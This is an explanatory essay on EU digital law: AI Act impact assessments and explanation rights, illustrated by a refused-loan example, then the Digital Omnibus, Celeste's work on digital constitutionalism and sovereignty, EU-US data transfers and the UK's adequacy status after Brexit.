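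| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | A duty to disclose the use of AI |
| Minimal | Spam filters, video games | No specific duties |

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems fall on the developers, but Article 27 applies to some organisations that use these systems: public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that score people's credit or price their life and health insurance. Before first use, they must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. It must describe how they will use the system, whom it may affect, the likely harms, who will oversee it, and how people can complain. They must then notify a supervisory authority of the results but do not need its approval.

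*Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (2025) notes that the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment overlaps widely with the data protection impact assessment that Article 35 of the GDPR already requires for risky processing. The *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies possible savings for organisations that must do both, but warns that different national formats could weaken the protection. The steps it lists include halting the planned use if the remaining risk is unacceptable. That step is important because without it the assessment could not stop a use from going ahead.

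Article 86 of the AI Act gives individuals a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

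### A refused loan

Suppose someone applies on a bank's website for a loan of €8,000, and a scoring system refuses within seconds. (This example is an illustration and not Celeste's own.)

Under the GDPR, the bank should have assessed the risks before it began using the system, and told the applicant about the automated decision when it collected their data. Article 22 clearly applies, since the regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The bank must therefore rely on one of the article's exceptions, probably contract or consent, and the applicant can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the refusal.

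The applicant can also ask how the system reached its result. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile operator had refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had actually used their data, and that trade secrets did not justify automatically refusing to give one.

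If a bank employee looks at the score and the file before signing the refusal, and is really free to decide otherwise, the decision is no longer "solely" automated and Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applies. The AI Act still applies, because it treats scoring an individual's credit as high-risk whoever takes the final decision. The developer must examine the training data for bias, which human review under the GDPR would not necessarily reveal. The bank must assign oversight to people able to overrule the system and complete the Article 27 assessment. The applicant can ask for an explanation under Article 86.

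But an explanation would not give the applicant a new decision. To seek one, they would have to use the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026. It lets consumers demand human review of a credit assessment that involves automated processing, even if a person was already involved. The directive therefore gives this applicant the strongest version of the right that Celeste and De Gregorio trace to human dignity.

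### The "braking" argument and the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act's part of this protection does not apply yet, because the EU has postponed it. *A ‘Braking’ of EU Digital Constitutionalism?* (Celeste, 2025), a blog post from November 2025, addresses the political pressures behind such changes. According to a summary on the news site PYMNTS, Celeste argues that the EU spent a decade building fundamental rights into its digital laws, and that these laws now serve as constitutional tools although they are not part of the EU's founding treaties. Non-binding texts also contributed, such as the 2022 European declaration on digital rights, which has a separate chapter in *Digital Constitutionalism, EU Digital Sovereignty Ambitions* (Celeste, 2025).

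In the post, Celeste sees two forces slowing this down. Inside the EU, Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness presented detailed regulation as an obstacle to innovation. From outside, the second Trump administration has turned laws such as the Digital Services Act into bargaining chips. Celeste proposes clarifying and streamlining digital law without deregulating, and strengthening digital sovereignty so that the EU can keep protecting rights.

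PYMNTS published the summary on 21 November 2025, two days after the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, but the summary mentions neither the Omnibus nor the AI Act. Applying the argument to them is an inference, though an easy one. Draghi had already demanded a "radical simplification of the GDPR" and a pause for the AI Act (Verfassungsblog, 2026).

The AI half of the package took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the high-risk duties for listed uses such as credit scoring were due to start in August 2026 but now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. The refused applicant's bank therefore has 16 more months before it must complete an Article 27 assessment. Article 86 is probably delayed too, since it depends on the postponed classification of systems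 as high-risk.

The same amendment also banned apps that use AI to undress people in pictures, along with AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced that month in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. "Braking" describes the delay well but not the ban. The EU seems readier to prohibit a plainly abusive product than to impose paperwork on banks, employers and manufacturers.

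The GDPR half of the Digital Omnibus matters more for Celeste's theory. It was still a proposal in June 2026, when Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) observed that the two halves had "diverged sharply". The Commission's text would change two articles that Celeste and De Gregorio rely on. Companies could refuse Article 15 access requests that they regard as abusive because the person wants the data for purposes other than data protection. Verfassungsblog's *The Ominous Omnibus* (2025) calls this a near copy of industry lobbying demands, and points out that journalists, workers and researchers use access requests to uncover unlawful practices. Under the revised Article 22, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Someone refused by a bank could still ask for human review, but would find it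 harder to argue that the bank should not have automated the decision.

These two articles do not have the same constitutional backing. The Charter guarantees access to one's data, so a court could strike down a restriction that went too far. It contains no right to a human decision, so Article 22, as a para-constitutional rule, is secure only while a legislative majority supports it. Someone who wanted to defend the present Article 22 in court would have to argue from dignity, much as Celeste and De Gregorio do, and persuade judges who have not relied on that argument so far.

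Celeste is right to distinguish streamlining from deregulating, but the distinction is hard to apply. *A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), a study for the European Parliament, also separates administrative simplification from more substantive changes. A single reporting form for several laws would be simplification. A delay is harder to classify because it leaves the duties unchanged but denies people their benefit for a time. The Commission also had a practical reason to delay, since the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were late.

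*The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, from the Jacques Delors Centre, doubts that deregulation would mainly benefit European companies, because foreign companies dominate the market. If so, the competitiveness argument is weaker than Draghi suggests, and Celeste's wish to combine rights with digital sovereignty looks more realistic. Truth on the Market, by contrast, complains that regulators have already stretched the GDPR into a "law of everything". Such critics would see the generous interpretation that Celeste and De Gregorio recommend as part of the problem.

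### Is "constitutional" the right word for these laws?

Alessandro Mantelero, an Italian scholar of data protection and human rights, regards the AI Act as a risk-based compromise that contains few principles. The loan example mostly supports his view. The applicant's rights to contest the decision and have a human review it come from other laws, and the Act adds an explanation and a self-assessment by the bank. The Act's preamble lists ethical principles, but they are not binding. Rules on training data may do more to reduce discrimination than a broad principle would, and Celeste and De Gregorio themselves accept that human review does not eliminate bias. These points defend the Act as regulation but do not answer Mantelero's criticism about principles.

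In the round table by Marketou and colleagues, Afroditi Marketou argues that EU digital rules are weakest in policing and migration, and several of the AI Act's provisions support her. The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in schools but not at borders. Police and migration authorities list their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. AI components of the EU's large border and police databases have until the end of 2030 to comply, and the Act does not apply to national security. The GDPR leaves police data to a separate directive.

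The exemptions are widest where the state can detain or deport someone, which is awkward for anyone who sees these laws as constitutional. Extending constitutional limits to companies presupposes that the limits on states are working. Marketou's preference for concrete legal tools also fits the case of the refused loan, where the consumer credit rules did what no general principle had done.

Petros Terzis makes the most radical objection in *Against digital constitutionalism* (2024). He grants that digital constitutionalism responds to a real problem, but argues that it describes market regulation in constitutional terms and ignores how companies produce digital technologies. In the loan example, the second complaint would be that Article 22 regulates the refusal but not the trade in personal data that made the score possible. That is unfair to the GDPR as a whole, which also restricts how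 companies collect and reuse data, but it is a reasonable criticism of an account built around Article 22.

The complaint about market regulation applies more strongly to the AI Act than to the GDPR. The Act rests mainly on the EU's power to build a single market, and its method comes from product safety law, in which manufacturers certify toys and lifts before selling them. The GDPR rests on a treaty article about data protection, although it also provides for the free movement of data between member states. Celeste and De Gregorio acknowledge that European data protection law had economic aims at first, but argue that protecting fundamental rights has since become an aim too, perhaps displacing the economic ones.

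*Standing up for the European Digital Constitution*, in the Common Market Law Review, goes further and defends the EU's digital rulebook as a whole, arguing that it can safeguard the institutions of liberal democracy if the EU enforces it properly. Celeste's functional approach offers a narrower reply, that a law written to build a market may still protect rights and limit power. This is true, and the case for calling Article 22 constitutional is good. But the Consumer Credit Directive passes the same test, as would much employment and tenancy law, and if all of these are constitutional, the word no longer distinguishes the GDPR from them.

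## Celeste on cross-border data, digital sovereignty and Brexit

Data crosses borders easily, but the regulators and courts that enforce people's rights over it have power only within their own territory. If an Irish company stores customer records in the United States and American intelligence agencies read them, the Irish regulator can't inspect the agencies and an Irish court can't order them to stop. The EU can refuse to let data go to countries that protect it poorly, apply its own law to companies abroad, or insist that data stay in Europe. Any of these can bring the EU into conflict with other states.

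Celeste's work on this conflict appears mainly in two books. He edited *Data Protection Beyond Borders* (2021) with John Quinn and Federico Fabbrini, an EU law scholar at Dublin City University. He edited *Data Protection and Digital Sovereignty Post-Brexit* (2023) with Róisín Á Costello, Edina Harbinja and Napoleon Xanthoulis.

### Sending data to the United States

Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, used Facebook, whose Irish subsidiary sent its users' data to the United States. After Edward Snowden revealed American mass surveillance in 2013, Schrems complained about these transfers to the Irish data protection authority. The transfers relied on Safe Harbour, a scheme the European Commission had declared adequate in 2000. In 2015 the Court of Justice struck down that decision because American law and practice did not protect the data adequately. The court held that a foreign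 system's protection must be essentially equivalent to the EU's, though it need not be identical.

The Commission and the US government negotiated a replacement, Privacy Shield. The court struck that down too, in Schrems II in 2020, because American agencies could still carry out surveillance on the transferred data and Europeans had too little access to a court if the agencies abused it. The judges upheld standard contractual clauses, in which the exporting and importing companies promise each other to protect the data.

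In *EU Data Protection Law Between Extraterritoriality and Sovereignty*, Celeste and Fabbrini (2021) conclude that the EU's Court of Justice used EU law to put growing pressure on the United States and that the EU was raising American data protection standards. The second conclusion was premature, since the court had just rejected the standards negotiated under this pressure. Later events partly support it, because in October 2022 President Biden ordered the intelligence agencies to limit surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate, and had a review court set up for complaints from Europeans. But a later president can revoke an executive order, so the improvement is less secure than a statute would be.

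### Removing content worldwide

In 2014 the Court of Justice held in Google Spain that people can ask a search engine to remove certain results from searches for their name. The GDPR later codified this "right to be forgotten". The French data protection authority, CNIL, penalised Google for not removing results from every national version of its search engine.

In Google v CNIL (September 2019), the EU Court of Justice sided with Google. It noted that many countries don't recognise the right to be forgotten or take a different approach to it, and found no sign that EU legislators had meant to extend it beyond the member states. Google must still remove the results from its versions for all EU countries and prevent, or at least seriously discourage, people in the EU from reaching them another way.

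About a week later the court decided a dispute between Facebook and Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian politician whom a user had insulted on the platform. An Austrian court had ordered Facebook to remove the post, and Facebook had blocked it only in Austria. The Court of Justice held that EU law doesn't prevent a national court from ordering worldwide removal, as long as the order respects international law.

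Celeste and Fabbrini see a good argument for worldwide removal, because a person's rights suffer wherever others can find the link. But such an order also restricts what people in other countries can read, and countries that respect human rights equally balance privacy and free speech differently. Worldwide orders may also be ineffective. In 2017, Canada's Supreme Court ordered Google to delist worldwide the websites of a company that had misused a competitor's trademarks. A federal court in California then blocked enforcement of the order in the United States.

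They call the two European rulings pragmatic attempts to avoid both imposing EU standards on others and letting every state assert control over its own data. This is fair, but they overstate the Facebook ruling when they call worldwide effect the court's "primary solution", because the court permitted such orders but did not require them. In the Google case, too, it left national authorities free to order worldwide delisting after weighing the rights involved. The two rulings are therefore closer than their outcomes suggest, and both leave the hardest decision to national authorities and courts. The Facebook case is also weak evidence about data protection law, since the judges were interpreting the e-Commerce Directive.

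Celeste and Fabbrini would prefer liberal democracies to agree on common rules, but they admit this will be far from easy. Canada and the United States, for example, could not agree even about trademarks.

### What the EU claims when it claims digital sovereignty

Sovereignty traditionally means supreme power over a territory and independence from outside interference. In *Digital Sovereignty in the EU*, Celeste (2021) describes the digital version as control over data, software and infrastructure, with an emphasis on independence. European politicians took up the term because American and Chinese companies dominate the market for digital services. Celeste thinks their main aim is to preserve European rights and values. As examples of the danger, he cites Snowden's documents, which showed that American agencies had access to Europeans' data, and a 2017 law that obliges Chinese companies to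 help their country's intelligence services.

Celeste divides the resulting policies into "centripetal" measures, which pull data and infrastructure into Europe, and "centrifugal" measures, which push EU law outwards. One centripetal measure is Gaia-X, a European cloud project that France and Germany launched in 2019. Another came that year from the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse, who banned Microsoft Office 365 from schools because American authorities might gain access to children's data. The commissioner lifted the ban within weeks, after talks with Microsoft. The GDPR is an example of a centrifugal measure, since it applies to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

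On this account, a state can exercise sovereignty without relying on territory, so applying a law abroad is not automatically imperialism. The same reasoning supports the United States' CLOUD Act, which lets police demand data that American companies store in other countries. Several states can then have a claim to the same file, and Celeste proposes comity, meaning that each state respects the others' legal choices.

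In *Brexit and the risks of digital sovereignism*, Celeste (2023) tries to define when a legitimate claim to digital sovereignty becomes "sovereignism". In his view, the EU may act to protect fundamental rights, but it goes wrong when it uses those rights to justify subsidising its own technology industry, or when it applies its law abroad without considering countries with other values. He proposes digital constitutionalism as a guide for keeping the EU to the aim of protecting rights, and international cooperation as a way to avoid what he calls imperialist or colonialist results.

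This test depends heavily on motive, which is hard to establish when a policy has several. In Digital Rights Ireland (2014), the Court of Justice struck down a law on storing records of people's calls and messages, partly because it did not require companies to keep the records in the EU, where independent authorities could supervise them. In 2021 Celeste called sectoral requirements of this kind "balanced". In 2023 he listed the same requirement among policies that become sovereignist if their only purpose is to promote European self-sufficiency or industry. Both statements can be true, but then no one can tell from a rule's content alone whether it is balanced or sovereignist.

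Subsidies raise the same difficulty, because the independence from foreign technology that Celeste has since called for will probably require public money. The Atlantic Council (2026) reported in February that EU policymakers are now trying to turn digital sovereignty into policy, possibly including limits on public purchasing from non-European companies.

### The environmental cost of independence

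*Digital Sovereignty and the Green Transition* (2025), which Celeste edited with Tamara Alvarez Robles, Gaël Depoorter and Tamara Favaro, addresses the environmental harm that the earlier work had left out. Celeste, Alvarez Robles and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Challenges of the EU Twin Transitions* that EU policy presents digitalisation and decarbonisation as "twin transitions". In *Sustainable Digital Sovereignty?*, Celeste and Perez Victorio (2025) argue that a digital industry made in Europe would duplicate capacity that exists elsewhere, using more energy, water and raw materials and creating more waste, with effects far outside the EU. They call a policy that ignores those effects "environmental sovereignism" and suggest a more "sober" use of digital technology.

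This changes the earlier account because a measure can have the right motive and still harm people elsewhere. It also changes the balance between the two directions, because Celeste and Perez Victorio think that extending EU standards abroad doesn't seem to damage the environment, whereas building at home does. Celeste had warned that the greener option, extending standards abroad, could become imperialist. The amount of environmental damage depends on whether European data centres add to foreign ones or replace them, and on the electricity each uses, neither of which legal analysis can determine.

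### How the United Kingdom became a third country

Personal data moves freely within the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Any other country is a "third country". Companies may send data there under specific safeguards, such as standard contractual clauses, but the simplest route is an adequacy decision. Before adopting one, the Commission examines the country's law and practice, including surveillance, and asks the European Data Protection Board for a non-binding opinion. Representatives of the member states then vote. The Commission must keep the decision under review and can suspend it, and the Court of Justice can strike it down.

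The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in domestic law as the "UK GDPR", but it lost automatic access to European data when the Brexit transition ended on 31 December 2020. The trade agreement reached that month let data flow for up to six more months, provided the UK left its data protection law essentially unchanged. On 28 June 2021, two days before that period ended, the Commission adopted two adequacy decisions, one for general transfers and one for law enforcement. The general decision would expire after four years, an unprecedented limit, and excluded data transferred for immigration control, as Fortune (2021) reported.

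### A bridle and a time bomb

In *Data Protection*, a chapter in a book on Brexit, Celeste (2021) argues that adequacy is a "bridle" on British law. Parliament is free to change the law, but the country could lose its access to data if the change is large. In a blog post that year, Celeste called the UK a "satellite state" in data protection, since it has to follow EU standards without helping to write them.

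The chapter also calls the decision a "time bomb" and identifies three weak points:

- British law let authorities restrict people's data rights where those rights might hinder immigration control. The Court of Appeal found this exemption unlawful in May 2021, which is why the Commission left immigration data out.
- British law allowed the general retention of communications records, which the Court of Justice had condemned in 2016 and again in 2020.
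- British intelligence agencies had wide surveillance powers and shared information with the United States through the Five Eyes alliance.

Celeste finds it paradoxical that leaving the EU exposed British national security law to more EU scrutiny, because as a member the UK could treat that field as outside EU law. This is only partly a paradox, because the 2020 ruling in a British case had already applied EU law to records that companies must hand over for national security.

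In July 2022 the government created another threat to the UK's adequacy status with the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which aimed to reduce bureaucracy and attract technology companies. Celeste described the UK as the first country in the world to move away from the EU model instead of towards it. The government estimated that losing adequacy would cost £1.4 billion, including £420 million for compliance. Celeste thought the bill would "very probably" fail the Commission's assessment, mainly because of its changes to the regulator and to companies' duties to document and check their own conduct.

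### How the warnings turned out

The bill never became law, and the next government passed a milder one, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

| Proposal in the 2022 bill | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 |
|---|---|
| End data protection officers and mandatory impact assessments | Dropped |
| Let companies refuse "vexatious" requests for data | Dropped |
| Let ministers set priorities for the regulator | Dropped |
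| Replace the Information Commissioner with a commission | Kept |
| Narrow the ban on fully automated decisions | Kept in a different form |
| Allow transfers to countries whose protection is not "materially lower" | Kept |

The Commission extended the 2021 adequacy decisions by six months and in December 2025 renewed them until December 2031. This fits well with the idea of adequacy as a bridle on UK reform, since the proposals that had worried Celeste most had largely been dropped. It doesn't prove that the bridle worked, because the government had also changed. Celeste's warning about the original bill remains untested.

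In 2021 Celeste considered it highly likely that the Court of Justice would "soon" undo the Commission's decision on data transfers to Britain, but the decision survived its full term. He had good legal grounds for his prediction. The Court's previous rulings show which surveillance powers it rejects and why, so a lawyer can reasonably infer that similar British powers are vulnerable. *An (in)adequate Data Protection Regime after Brexit?* (Santatzoglou and Tzanou, 2023) also connected the future of transfers to Britain's bulk surveillance powers. But the Court's rulings don't show whether or when anyone will bring a case, or how much divergence the Commission will tolerate from a neighbour it wants to trade with, which is partly a political choice.

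The EU's standard can also change. The Digital Omnibus's proposals on access requests and automated decisions resemble parts of the British bill. If the EU adopts the proposals, the UK will find it easier to show that its protection is essentially equivalent.

### A third agreement with the United States

The EU-US Data Privacy Framework replaced Privacy Shield in July 2023 and relies on Biden's executive order. The UK joined that October through an extension to it, which supports Celeste's description of the UK as a satellite. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, even though the two Schrems rulings had struck down its predecessors, as Wery (2025) reported in *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*. The judges accepted that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval if a court could review the collection afterwards.

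Philippe Latombe, the French politician who brought that case, is still pursuing it. The court has allowed Microsoft to intervene on the Commission's side, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft поможет Еврокомиссии отстоять механизм передачи данных из ЕС в США* (2026). Schrems announced another lawsuit in July 2026, as Rath (2026) reported in *Datentransfers in die USA*.

Schrems was reacting to Trump v. Slaughter, a US Supreme Court ruling about the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces companies' promises under the framework. noyb, the organisation Schrems founded, says in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) that the ruling means the agency may no longer be independent. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reported in November that EU and US officials do not think this threatens the framework's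 validity.

The Schrems rulings give limited guidance here because they concerned surveillance and access to a court, not the independence of a consumer regulator. Celeste and Fabbrini also discuss two closer cases, in which the Court of Justice ruled against Germany in 2010 and Austria in 2012 because their data protection authorities were not fully independent. If the judges demand the same of a foreign regulator, the framework could well be struck down. But they could decide that "essentially equivalent" allows a different kind of supervision.
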